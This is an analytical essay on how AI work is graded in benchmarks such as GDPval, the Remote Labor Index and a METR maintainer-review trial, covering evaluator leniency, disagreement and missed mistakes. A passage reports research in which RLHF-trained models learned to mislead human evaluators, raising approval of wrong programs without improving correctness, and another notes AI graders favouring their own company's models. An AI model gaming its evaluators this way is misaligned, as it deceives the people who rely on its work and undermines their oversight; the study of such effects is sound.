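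However, the scale combines whether the AI's work is as good as the freelancer's with whether the client would accept it, and the two can differ. Suppose an AI's logo is a little weaker than the freelancer's, but the client would happily use it. It doesn't quite deserve a 2, because it isn't as good as the freelancer's, but it doesn't fit the description of a 1 either. In GDPval, about half of GPT-5's losses were of this sort. Under the index's instructions, the AI's work may have minor flaws if the freelancer's work has similar ones, which Mazeika and colleagues call a "zone of acceptable error". This doesn't help when the freelancer's work is better than the client needed.

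With the agents of 2025, few deliverables can have been such close calls. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the problems that evaluators described in roughly 400 evaluations:

| Problem | Share of AI deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

A deliverable could have several of these problems. One agent made an eight-second video when the client asked for eight minutes. In some architectural projects, the house looked different from one view to the next. The few successes were mainly in editing sound, generating images, writing reports and programming interactive charts.

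### Why the index also has Elo scores

The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects (2.5%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with two. When scores are this low, one lucky project can change the ranking. A model can also improve a lot without raising the automation rate, because an animation that goes from childish to nearly professional still counts as a failure.

Mazeika and colleagues therefore had evaluators compare pairs of AI deliverables and say which was closer to being acceptable. If both were acceptable, the one with the higher overall quality won. On the resulting Elo scale, the freelancers are set at 1,000 points, while Manus has 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro has 411. The 98-point gap between the two agents means that evaluators should prefer Manus about 64% of the time, which is much easier to detect than the difference between six successes and two. Elo scores can also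 rank agents differently from automation rates. ChatGPT agent had fewer successes than GPT-5 (three against four) but a higher Elo score (454 against 436).

Elo scores show progress below the cutoff, but they can't replace it. A three-minute video may be closer to the brief than an eight-second one, but a client who ordered eight minutes can't use either. The scores also don't convert accurately into automation rates. Manus is 491 points behind the freelancers, which implies that it should match or beat them 5.6% of the time, more than twice its actual rate. Each agent gets a single score based on all the comparisons, so the score won't fit each comparison exactly.

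### From 2.5% to 15.8%

By early 2026, the best automation rate was 4.17%, achieved by Claude Opus 4.6. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

Some reports give 16.1% for Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators could score only 218 of its projects before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed all the others, its rate would have been 14.6%. Both rates are consistent with 35 successes, and the current 15.8% is consistent with 38 out of 240, so the evaluators probably scored the missing projects later.

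Fable 5's 15.8% is also the top score on the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and there seem to be no later results. Anthropic has since released models including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, so the best current models would probably score higher.

The counts are still small, so the five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be chance. Fable 5 has 18 more successes than Opus 4.8, which is harder to attribute to chance.

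Part of the rise comes from a better set-up for the agents. The spending limit per project rose from $30 at launch to $50 in July, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. The July agents also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. The Center for AI Safety found that this critic improved results. The leaderboard has no older model with the new set-up, so how much of the rise is due to the models themselves is unknown. But the three July models had similar set-ups and still ranged from 6.3% to 15.8%, so the choice of model matters.

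People gave all of these ratings. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which it had adjusted to agree with people about earlier models. For GPT-5.5, the judge reported an acceptance rate of 17.9%, while people had found 6.25%. One project suggests how this can happen. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D model to notice. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. That is some reason to trust the order in GDPval-AA too, but not to treat AI judges' scores as acceptance rates.

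### Why the three studies disagree

All three studies tested GPT-5 or included it among their leading models, so differences between models can't explain much of the gap in their results:

| | MIT survey | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Written answers | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | Design, video, audio and 3D models |
| Time for a person | 2.75 hours (median) | About 7 hours (average) | 11.5 hours (median) |
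| Compared with | What a manager would want | An expert's deliverable | A freelancer's deliverable |
| Success means | Usable without edits | As good or better | As good or better, and acceptable to a client |
| Result | Above 70% (leading models of mid-2025, tasks of about 1.5 hours) | 39% (GPT-5) | 1.7% (GPT-5) |

The cutoff alone could explain the difference between the survey and GDPval. By the rough calculation above, about 82% of GPT-5's work in GDPval was usable, which is no worse than the survey's result. The survey's rates fall from 60% to 50% when the cutoff rises from "minimally sufficient" to "average".

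The reference standard matters too, but its effect is hard to separate from the cutoff's, because a better reference lowers the success rate just as a higher cutoff does. GDPval's professionals were highly experienced and carefully selected, so matching them is presumably harder than matching the average worker a survey participant has in mind. Researchers could separate the two effects by having experts rate GDPval's deliverables on the MIT scale and showing only half of the experts the professional's version.

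GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval but 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. The grading standard explains little of this gap, because both compare AI work with a professional's deliverable and count a tie as a success. Project length doesn't seem to be the main reason either. In GDPval, models did best on tasks of up to two hours and got steadily worse on longer ones, but in the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stay flat or rise slightly as projects get longer.

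File problems explain some of the gap. Corrupted or unusable files affected 17.6% of deliverables in the Remote Labor Index, while Patwardhan and colleagues found unusable files in about 1% of samples. But even if every deliverable with a bad file had succeeded, the best agent's rate in the Remote Labor Index would have been only about 20%, roughly half of GPT-5's rate in GDPval.

Having to produce files isn't always a disadvantage. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on GDPval tasks that called for plain text, compared with 46% for PDFs, 45% for Excel files and 48% for PowerPoint. The comparison isn't clean, because the plain-text tasks come from different occupations than the file tasks, but one would expect the opposite pattern if files were the main obstacle. Formatting does make some difference.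 GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points when Patwardhan and colleagues told it to convert its documents to images and check them before submitting.

That leaves the type of work as the most likely reason for the very low rates in the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing and related categories, partly because AI could already do many of those projects, while the MIT researchers kept only tasks that GPT-4 had classified as ones where a language model would save time. The two studies would therefore give different results even with the same evaluators and cutoff.

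"Type of work" still covers several factors that the evidence can't separate. An agent that delivers a bad ring may not understand how a jeweller sets a stone, or it may understand this but be unable to use the 3D software. The July results involved more professional programs as well as better models, so they don't show which problem was holding the agents back.

Like the MIT survey, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the model complete instructions. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this helps by cutting GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

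### Is a professional's work a fixed standard?

A reference deliverable is one person's attempt at a task, and some attempts are better than others. A model may do equally good work on two tasks but match the reference on only one of them, because the other reference is better.

When the professionals' reference work varies in quality, win rates move towards 50%, which raises the scores of weak models and lowers those of strong ones. Suppose the quality of a model's work follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average 1 point below the professionals'. The model would win 16% of the time if all the references were equally good, but 24% if they varied as much as its own work, because it would sometimes be compared with a weak one. A model whose average is 1 point above the professionals' would win 84% of the time against uniform references and 76% against varied ones.

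The Remote Labor Index has some protection against weak references. Mazeika and colleagues checked that each freelancer's deliverable completed the project, and clients had paid for most of the deliverables. The AI's work must both match the reference and be acceptable to a client. GDPval's reviewers checked the tasks repeatedly, but the better of two poor reports still wins the comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost analysis ignores the possibility that the professional's work is also unsatisfactory.

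The objection is strongest for comparisons between occupations. The 220 tasks include only five per occupation, so a high score in one occupation could come from a couple of weak references. The objection matters much less for comparisons between models, because they are all judged against the same references. The references also stay the same from year to year, whereas a survey participant's idea of average work may change.

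A second freelancer with the same skills wouldn't score 100% either, so 100% is the wrong benchmark for a score like 15.8%. If there were no ties, each freelancer would beat the other on about half of the projects. With ties, the second freelancer would score between 50% and 100%, depending on how often evaluators judged the two deliverables equally good. When METR asked software maintainers to review human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, the maintainers approved only about 68%. Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index reports a score for a second professional. Paying one to redo a few dozen of the projects would show how far 15.8% is from a competent person's score.

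## How evaluators err: disagreement, leniency and missed mistakes

An acceptance rate depends on the evaluators as well as the work. When maintainers reject human code that their projects had already accepted, one of the two decisions was probably a mistake, and evaluators of AI work make such mistakes too. Some raise the acceptance rate, some lower it, and some help one model more than another.

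### Good work rejected, bad work accepted

If *q* is again the share of outputs that meet the need, and evaluators accept a share *s* of those and a share *f* of the rest, then

$$\text{acceptance rate} = q\,s + (1-q)\,f$$

If evaluators accept 90% of good work and 30% of bad work, a model that gets 40% of its work right has an acceptance rate of 54%, and one that gets 60% right has a rate of 66%. Their acceptance rates differ by 12 points, although the true gap is 20.

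These evaluators overrate both models, but they would underrate a very good one. The more bad work there is, the more of it they can accept by mistake, and the more good work there is, the more of it they can wrongly reject. The two errors cancel when

$$q = \frac{f}{f + (1-s)}$$

which is 75% in this example. A perfect model would score only 90%, and a model that never got anything right would still score 30%. So the same evaluators, with the same habits, can flatter this year's models and be unfair to those of a few years later.

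Mertens and colleagues project acceptance rates of up to 97% by 2030, using a curve that approaches 100%. But if evaluators reject one good answer in ten, perhaps because they dislike its tone or have a strict boss in mind, the rate cannot exceed 90% unless they also change.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They solve the equation for the true rate:

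$$q = \frac{\text{acceptance rate} - f}{s - f}$$

Applied to the MIT survey's acceptance rate of 60%, this gives very different answers depending on the evaluators:

| Good work accepted | Bad work accepted | True rate behind a 60% acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 71% |
| 90% | 10% | 63% |
| 90% | 30% | 50% |
| 95% | 50% | 22% |

The survey doesn't estimate *s* or *f*, so we can't tell from it which row is closest. Someone could find out for a restaurant bill by checking every answer. For a leadership programme, "good" would have to mean something like what careful experts conclude given plenty of time, which is much harder to establish.

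### How often do evaluators agree?

If two experts disagree about the same piece of work, at least one has misjudged its quality, so agreement gives some idea of how large their errors are. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a judgment 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two experts is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so choosing opposite winners counts as 0 and a winner against a tie counts as 0.5. Agreement averaged 70.8% in GDPval.

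That is less impressive than it sounds, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Chance agreement is even higher for weak models. GPT-4o's win rate was only 12.5%, and two experts who ignored the work and picked the model at random at that rate would agree 78% of the time. For GPT-5, with a win rate of 39%, the same calculation gives 52%. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was indeed highest for the less capable models, whose work is easier to tell apart from a professional's.

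If every comparison has a right answer and the experts' mistakes are independent, 71% agreement implies that each expert is wrong about 18% of the time. These errors would pull win rates towards 50%, so a model whose work is really better in 30% of comparisons would score 37%. Averaging over more experts would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias. Taking a majority vote of three experts on each comparison would reduce the bias, because it cuts the error rate from 18% to about 8%.

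The Remote Labor Index uses a majority vote of three evaluators, and Mazeika and colleagues report agreement of 94.4%. But high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every deliverable fails, and the six agents in the original study had an average automation rate of about 1.8%. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of deliverables at random would agree 94.2% of the time.

The 94.4% is also consistent with considerable disagreement about the few deliverables that had a chance of passing. If it is the share of pairs of evaluators who agreed, the votes were split on about 8.4% of deliverables, since two of the three pairs disagree in a two-to-one split. That is more than four times the share that passed, so in most of these cases one evaluator would have accepted the work and been outvoted. With a single evaluator per deliverable, the average automation rate would have been between 3% and 5%.

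When good work is this rare, even occasional false acceptances matter. If 2% of deliverables are good and each evaluator passes 3% of the bad ones, a single evaluator would accept more bad deliverables than good ones. A majority of three would pass only about 0.3% of the bad ones if their mistakes are independent. Mazeika and colleagues also audited every deliverable that evaluators had marked as a success. This audit can catch false acceptances but not false rejections, so any remaining error is more likely to make the automation rate too low than too high.

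Evaluators of the Remote Labor Index agreed much less often when they compared two AI deliverables and could choose either one or a tie. They gave the same answer 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. They favoured opposite agents in only 5.9% of cases, and in the remaining disagreements one evaluator picked a winner and the other chose a tie. If those count as half an agreement, as in GDPval, the agreement rate is about 75%, close to GDPval's 70.8%. So the gap between the Remote Labor Index's 94.4% and GDPval's 70.8% seems to come mostly from what the evaluators had to decide, and is weak evidence of which study had better evaluators.

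Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to agree less often on acceptance as AI deliverables become more complex, and suggest more experienced evaluators and longer reviews as a remedy. Agreement should also fall because evaluators agree less often by chance as the acceptance rate rises toward 50%. At Claude Fable 5's automation rate of 15.8%, two evaluators accepting work at random would agree only 73% of the time. Agreement could therefore drop from 94% to 85% even if evaluators had become better at their job.

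Mertens and colleagues can't measure how often evaluators agree, because nearly every answer in the MIT survey has only one rating. The overall rate can still be right if strict and lenient participants balance out. But there are two possible explanations for the 27% of answers with the top rating. Those answers may be so good that almost any evaluator would call them superior, in which case a firm could look for the tasks on which AI does superior work and give those to AI. Or most answers may be of similar quality, each with about a 27% chance of getting an evaluator who would call it superior, in which case there would be no such tasks to find.

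Asking new participants to rate the answers to 500 of the task instances would help to settle this. It would take 2,500 ratings, adding about 4% to the survey's total.

The attention checks give limited evidence about the size of the problem. Participants who failed one check accepted about as many answers as the others, but their ratings separated newer models from older ones less clearly. This would happen if less attentive people both accept more bad answers and reject more good ones. Attentive participants surely make some mistakes too, so the real differences between models are larger than those measured even from attentive participants' ratings.

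### How lenient are evaluators?

To test whether evaluators are too generous, researchers need work whose true quality they know. In *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*, Kusterer and Sliwka (2023) paid 780 people on Amazon's crowdworking site to type out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, ten to a page, with a time limit for each page. Other participants, acting as supervisors, each saw one worker's result on either one or four of the ten pages, along with the distribution of all workers' results, and estimated what percentage of the 100 images the worker had got right.

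The researchers varied what depended on the estimate. These are the averages for supervisors who saw one page:

| What depended on the rating | True performance | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.6 | 43.2 |
| The supervisor's pay, which was higher for accurate ratings | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| The worker's bonus | 42.8 | 51.5 |
| Both | 42.4 | 46.7 |

Supervisors were accurate on average when nothing was at stake, but they added almost nine points when the worker's bonus depended on the rating. The bonus was two cents per point, so the higher rating gave the worker, a stranger to them, only about 17 cents more. Paying the supervisors for accuracy removed about two thirds of the increase.

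Kusterer and Sliwka explain the pattern with a model in which a supervisor weighs kindness against accuracy. In slightly simplified notation, the best rating from the supervisor's point of view is

$$\text{rating} = \text{best estimate} + \frac{w\,(B+b)}{k+K}$$

Here *w* is how much the supervisor cares about the worker, *B* is the bonus per rating point, and *b* is the pleasure the worker gets from a good rating even without money. *k* is the supervisor's own wish to be accurate, and *K* is the payment for accuracy. A larger bonus raises the rating, and a larger payment for accuracy lowers it. The supervisors' accuracy when nothing was at stake suggests that *b* was close to zero.

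In this model, good and bad workers get the same number of added points, and the data are consistent with that. This leniency leaves the workers' ranking unchanged but lets more of them pass. If the pass mark is 50 and the results are treated as bell curves, about 31% of the workers actually reached it, but based on the ratings, 39% would pass when nothing is at stake and 52% when a bonus is at stake.

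The first of those increases, from 31% to 39%, comes mostly from noise in individual ratings, not from leniency. The ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, compared with 16 for true performance, so many workers who belonged just below the pass mark were rated above it. Evaluators can therefore be right on average and still pass too many workers. If the pass mark were well below the average, the same noise would make the pass rate too low.

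More evidence made the ratings more accurate but not less generous. Supervisors who saw four pages instead of one still gave an average rating of 50.4 when a bonus depended on it.

In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) gave the language model GPT-5-mini the same information that the one-page supervisors had seen. For the same page result, people's ratings were 9.7 points higher when a bonus depended on them, while the model's ratings didn't change. The model was also far more consistent, with the page result and the bonus together explaining 99% of the variation in its ratings and 27% of the variation in people's. Its ratings were closer than people's to the workers' true performance, by about 9 points without a bonus and almost 13 with one.

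AI's advantage over human evaluators depends on having a clear standard, so it doesn't by itself justify replacing them. Rilke and Sliwka also asked GPT-5-mini to rate the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies and to give the lowest of five ratings to the worst 20%. When it rated them one at a time, it gave only 0.2% the lowest rating. It was also too generous with job applications of deliberately varied quality when the scale used labels such as "meets expectations". It came close to the right distribution when it rated five applications at once and the scale specified what share belonged at each level.

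The wording of the MIT scale is closer to "meets expectations" than to a percentage of images. "Minimally sufficient" has no number attached, and participants didn't see how other answers had scored. They did see five answers to the same problem, which probably helped them tell better answers from worse ones, but it's harder to say whether it made them stricter. In Rilke and Sliwka's tests of the language model, rating in groups lowered the average rating for job applications but raised it for chief executives.

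No worker's bonus depended on the MIT ratings, so participants didn't have the motive that made the supervisors in Kusterer and Sliwka's study generous. Those supervisors rated accurately when nothing was at stake, but they had an exact definition of performance and a chart of everyone's results. Their accuracy is therefore weak evidence that people without either would be accurate too.

### Does it matter if evaluators know that AI did the work?

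The evaluators in the MIT survey and GDPval weren't told which work came from AI, though many may have guessed. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes and that Claude often wrote in the first person.

Kusterer and Sliwka's results suggest one way that knowing AI did the work could affect ratings. If evaluators are generous because someone benefits, they may be kinder when they believe they are judging a colleague than when they know they are judging software. A survey that hides the source would then overstate how much AI work managers would accept if they knew where it came from. This effect should be small in the MIT survey, where nobody's pay was at stake and the supposed author was anonymous.

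Knowing the source can also change what evaluators check. A manager who has seen chatbots invent references might look up every reference in an AI report and none in a colleague's, which would lower *f* for AI work alone. A manager who trusts computers with arithmetic might check a restaurant bill added up by a person but not one added up by AI. The direction of the effect probably depends on the task and the manager's experience, so there is no single correction to apply to a blind study. A survey could measure the effect by telling a random half of its participants that the answers came from AI.

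### Mistakes that evaluators don't notice

The hotel rosters in the MIT survey show how small mistakes get past a reader. Mertens and colleagues present the better roster as an example of a good answer, and it is much better than the other. According to its notes, a runner will be on call from 9:00 to 17:00 every day because one of the lifts is broken. But on Saturday the table shows him leaving at 16:00, three hours before the wedding. On Sunday, the last front desk agent leaves at 21:00, and only a lobby host stays until 23:00.

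A manager who noticed both problems could fix them in a minute. But strictly speaking, an evaluator who notices them should give the roster a 6, which is a fail, while one who misses them could easily give it a 9.

Obvious faults can also distract from less obvious ones. Another task in the survey was to plan a training session on a new login system for 25 office workers, one of them visually impaired. The weaker answer suggested sign-language interpretation for accessibility, which is meant for deaf people. According to Mertens and colleagues, the participant found this answer confusing and incomplete and noted missing steps. These complaints are fair, but they concern obvious gaps and don't include the sign-language mistake. The mistake made no difference here because the answer was bad anyway, but it might have gone unnoticed in an otherwise excellent plan.

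*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers designed one task, a business case, so that AI would get it wrong. The right answer depended on details in interview notes as well as on a spreadsheet. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. Yet graders thought the AI users' recommendations were better written and better argued, even when they were wrong. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might well solve the case, but the result still matters because it shows that graders can see quality in a wrong recommendation.

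Training can make this worse. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to produce the kind of output that human judges approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared models before and after RLHF. On question answering, human approval rose by 9.4 points with a general-purpose training signal and by 6.0 points with a task-specific one. On programming, it rose by 14.3 points. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases.

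On the programming tasks, the share of outputs that evaluators judged wrongly rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. This 14.4-point rise is almost exactly the same as the rise in approval. By the formula at the start of this section, if the share of correct programs (*q*) and the share of those that evaluators accept (*s*) both stay the same, approval can rise only because evaluators accept more wrong programs. Each extra wrong program they accept adds one approval and one mistake, so the two numbers rise by the same amount. The published figures are consistent with nearly all of the extra approval going to programs that didn't work.

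The evaluators also became more confident in these wrong verdicts. Models trained on the intended goal, instead of an imperfect stand-in for it, misled people far less often when the models were wrong. So the problem was the training signal, and more training doesn't necessarily cause it.

This matters for measuring progress as well as for judging single models. Among frontier models in the MIT survey, the acceptance rate rises by about 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Suppose half of the answers are good and this share stays the same, but participants go from accepting 30% of the bad answers to accepting 40% in a year because the writing gets more convincing. The acceptance rate would rise by five points, about half of the observed gain. The ratings alone can't rule out that persuasiveness explains most of the trend, but this is unlikely because there is plenty of other evidence that models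 improved over this period.

### How long does it take to find a mistake?

Evaluators can reject a piece of work after finding one glaring fault, but they have to check all of it to accept it responsibly, so reviews of bad work can be short. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index had up to 20 minutes per deliverable and took 11.4 minutes on average, for projects that had taken the median freelancer 11.5 hours. That is more than enough time to notice that a video lasts eight seconds when the client ordered eight minutes, but it might not be enough to find a misplaced wall in a building design that looks right in every picture.

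GDPval's experts spent over an hour on the average comparison but agreed only 71% of the time. Some of this disagreement was surely about taste rather than missed mistakes.

There is little evidence on whether longer reviews help. In Kusterer and Sliwka's experiment, supervisors who took longer made slightly smaller errors, with a rank correlation of −0.10 between time and squared error. The length of the explanation they later wrote for their rating predicted error somewhat better, at −0.17. Both correlations may arise because conscientious supervisors take longer and write more, and would have been more accurate anyway. The task was also unusual in that supervisors had only one number and a chart to look at. Extra time may help more with a long report, where an evaluator can use it to check more of the content.

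If review times stay the same while AI work improves, evaluators will probably accept a larger share of the remaining bad deliverables by mistake. Obvious faults, such as eight-second videos, disappear first, and the remaining faults take longer to find.

### Errors that favour one model

Evaluators can rank models in the wrong order if they are easier on one model's faults than on another's, for example because its work is better designed. If a model gets half of its work right, and good design raises the share of its bad work that evaluators accept from 20% to 40%, its acceptance rate will be ten percentage points higher than that of an equally good model with a plainer style.

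GPT-5 had the opposite problem in GDPval, where it followed instructions best but lost mainly because of formatting. Stray black squares appeared in more than half of the PDFs it made, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. Telling it to check its own files got rid of the squares and reduced the PowerPoint figure to 64%.

The experts reasonably marked down a PDF full of black squares, since no client wants one. But a manager who only needs text to paste into the company's own template has good reason to ignore the squares and care more about whether the work follows the instructions. For that manager, GDPval could rank GPT-5 and Claude in the wrong order, even if every expert judged carefully.

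AI judges can be biased towards particular models. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader from GPT-5 that agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The grader did worse on the work of capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with earlier findings that language models tend to favour their own answers. If the additional errors behind the five-point gap in average agreement mostly benefit one company's models, they can affect a ranking more than a larger number of random errors would.

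### Real managers make mistakes too

A defender of acceptance rates can reply that real managers, like survey evaluators, skim, favor a tidy layout and miss details like the runner who goes home at 16:00. If the aim is to predict what managers will accept, an evaluator who makes the same mistakes is better than one who makes none.

Managers aren't neutral judges of people. Rilke and Sliwka collected rating distributions from published studies of firms with five-point scales, and the two lowest ratings were very rare in all of them. *Social Ties and Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Breuer, Nieken and Sliwka, 2010) compared supervisors' ratings in a call-centre company with more objective measures of the same employees' performance. For equal performance, ratings were higher in smaller teams. There was also some evidence that supervisors were more lenient with employees they had rated before.

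The reply works for the question "Would managers use this?" as long as survey participants make the same mistakes as managers, which is less certain. Much of what distorts managers' ratings of employees, such as bonuses and personal ties, is missing when they judge a chatbot's answer. Managers also have to deal with the consequences of their mistakes, which gives them a reason to be careful that survey participants lack. A restaurant manager who has had to apologise for a wrong bill, for example, may check the next one more closely than a survey participant would. In Kusterer and Sliwka's experiment, a modest payment for accuracy removed most of the leniency.

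The reply also has some merit when the question is how AI compares with people. If managers accept 90% of good work and 30% of bad work from everyone, an employee who gets 90% of tasks right has an acceptance rate of 84%, and a model that gets 60% right has a rate of 66%. The model's rate should then be compared with 84%, not 100%. But the 18-point gap between the acceptance rates still understates the 30-point gap in tasks done correctly.

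The reply fails if the question is whether the work is good. If a survey participant approves bills that charge twice for the calamari, and a real manager would have approved them too, the survey has predicted the manager's decision correctly, but the guests still pay $6.48 too much.

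## What code maintainers accept, in trials and in practice

Judgments about software are easier to check than judgments about a leadership programme. A programmer who wants to change a shared project submits a pull request, a proposed set of edits to its code. Automated tests can run the edited program, a maintainer can read the edits and decide whether to merge them, and anyone can look up later whether the project kept them. These three checks often give different results for the same change.

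### Passing the tests and passing review

A METR trial published in March 2026 compared test results with the decisions of four maintainers. It used 95 issues from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) in SWE-bench Verified, which uses automated tests to score solutions to 500 real software issues. The solutions came from five models released between mid-2024 and the second half of 2025.

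The maintainers reviewed 296 AI changes and 47 human ones. They accepted each change or asked for revisions, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being ready to merge. They knew people had written some of the changes, but not which ones. METR told them to overlook missing tests because nobody had set the models up to write proper ones, so the trial was more lenient than a real review in this respect.

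Of the AI changes, 265 had passed the automated tests. METR counted every change that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. This seems reasonable, because maintainers also reviewed 31 failed changes, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where a valid solution had failed the tests.

The models' acceptance rates were on average 34.9 percentage points below their test scores. But the maintainers accepted only 68% of the previously merged human changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A rate of 34%, for example, becomes 50%. The test scores stay the same because all the human changes pass the tests. The adjustment reduces the average gap to 24.2 points.

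These two gaps are enough to work out the averages behind them. If *m* is the average acceptance rate before the adjustment, dividing it by 0.68 must raise it by 34.9 − 24.2 = 10.7 points:

$$\frac{m}{0.68} - m = 10.7, \qquad \text{so } m \approx 23\%$$

The average test score was therefore about 58%. By this calculation, maintainers rejected about 61% of the changes that passed the tests, and the adjustment lowers that to 42%. METR says that roughly half of the test-passing changes would not be merged, even after the adjustment.

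### Is it right to divide by 68%?

Dividing the AI acceptance rate by the human acceptance rate gives the true share of good AI changes under three uncertain assumptions: all the human changes were good, maintainers reject good AI changes as often as good human ones, and maintainers never accept a bad change.

Maintainers surely accept some bad changes. If they accept 20% of the bad ones, the formula for evaluators' errors implies that about 40% of the changes that passed the tests are good. METR's adjustment gives 58%, which would overstate the models' performance.

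Some of the human changes may also fall short of today's standards, since the projects merged them years ago. A maintainer who rejects such a change isn't making a mistake, and dividing by 68% makes allowance for the same shortcomings in AI changes. The adjustment helps show whether AI meets the standard that human contributors have met, but not whether a maintainer would merge the change now.

Other errors would make the adjustment too small. Maintainers may have recognised human changes from their own projects and accepted them more readily, in which case 68% is too high. And if good AI changes tend to be closer to the cutoff than good human ones, maintainers will wrongly reject a larger share of them.

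The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 changes. Its margin of error is about plus or minus 13 points, which METR's confidence intervals don't include. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points with a baseline at the low end of that range (55%) and about 30 points at the high end (81%). The gap would disappear only if the baseline were as low as 39%, so there is almost certainly a gap, but its size is uncertain.

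METR warns against using the 68% baseline to compare AI with people. Human contributors usually revise their changes after a maintainer comments, while the models had one attempt and no feedback. A person's first draft might well score lower than the baseline. Many projects still have the first drafts of old pull requests, so maintainers could review those blind as well.

### Almost ready to merge

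METR repeated the analysis with a lower cutoff, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. The AI percentages in this table are calculations from the published gaps:

| | All AI changes | AI changes that passed the tests | Human changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| At least 80% of the way | 34% | 59% | 85% |
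| Accepted | 23% | 39% | 68% |

The lower cutoff shrinks the unadjusted gap between tests and maintainers from 35 points to 24. METR describes the adjusted results as very similar to those for acceptance, which seems a little strong, since test-passing AI changes succeed 58% as often as human ones with the stricter cutoff and 69% as often with the lower one. Still, about four in ten of the AI changes that passed every test weren't close to mergeable, so maintainers' fussiness about the last details explains only part of the gap.

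METR also calculated time horizons from both kinds of judgment:

| Model | Changes that passed the tests | 50% horizon by tests | 50% horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

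GPT-5 ranks second of the five models by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers' decisions. METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. The exact horizons are uncertain because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length, so the difference between two minutes and four means little. But GPT-5's drop is large enough to suggest that using maintainers' decisions instead of tests can change which model looks better.

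Acceptance also rose more slowly than the test scores, with a gap of 9.6 percentage points a year after the adjustment. METR considers this weak evidence. The gap has a standard error of 5.5 points, shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1 when only the leading models are included, and reverses for scikit-learn. It also depends on measuring progress in percentage points. The published differences imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and unadjusted acceptance by about 12.5. Each increase is about half of the corresponding average rate, so in relative terms acceptance rose about as fast as the test scores.

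### Why maintainers said no

Maintainers could reject a change because it didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or fell short on code quality, for example by being wordy or ignoring the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 had barely more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its work was much closer to acceptable, because many changes that would have failed the tests with the older model now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on code quality.

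This trial followed a smaller METR study of August 2025, in which METR's own staff found none of 15 submissions mergeable. Every submission had at least three of the five kinds of problem that the staff looked for. Formatting and similar problems affected 73% of the submissions that failed the tests and 75% of those that passed. Only four submissions passed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that code that passes the tests is tidier.

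The two studies' results differ partly because their tasks differed in size. Human solutions averaged over 500 changed lines in the earlier study and about 17 in the later one. A reviewer has more to object to in a longer change, and a single objection is enough to reject it.

The maintainers' strictness may also matter. The adjusted gap between tests and maintainers was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so the project's standards can't be separated from that maintainer's own strictness.

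METR thinks that better instructions could resolve many of the quality problems. This is plausible, because a model that leaves out documentation can usually add it when asked. The trial therefore measures how often first attempts by models that are now more than a year old are good enough.

### FrontierCode's written standards

Reviewing every new model's work takes maintainers a lot of time. For its benchmark FrontierCode, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, asked maintainers to write down their standards in advance. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, writing the request and the criteria for judging a solution.

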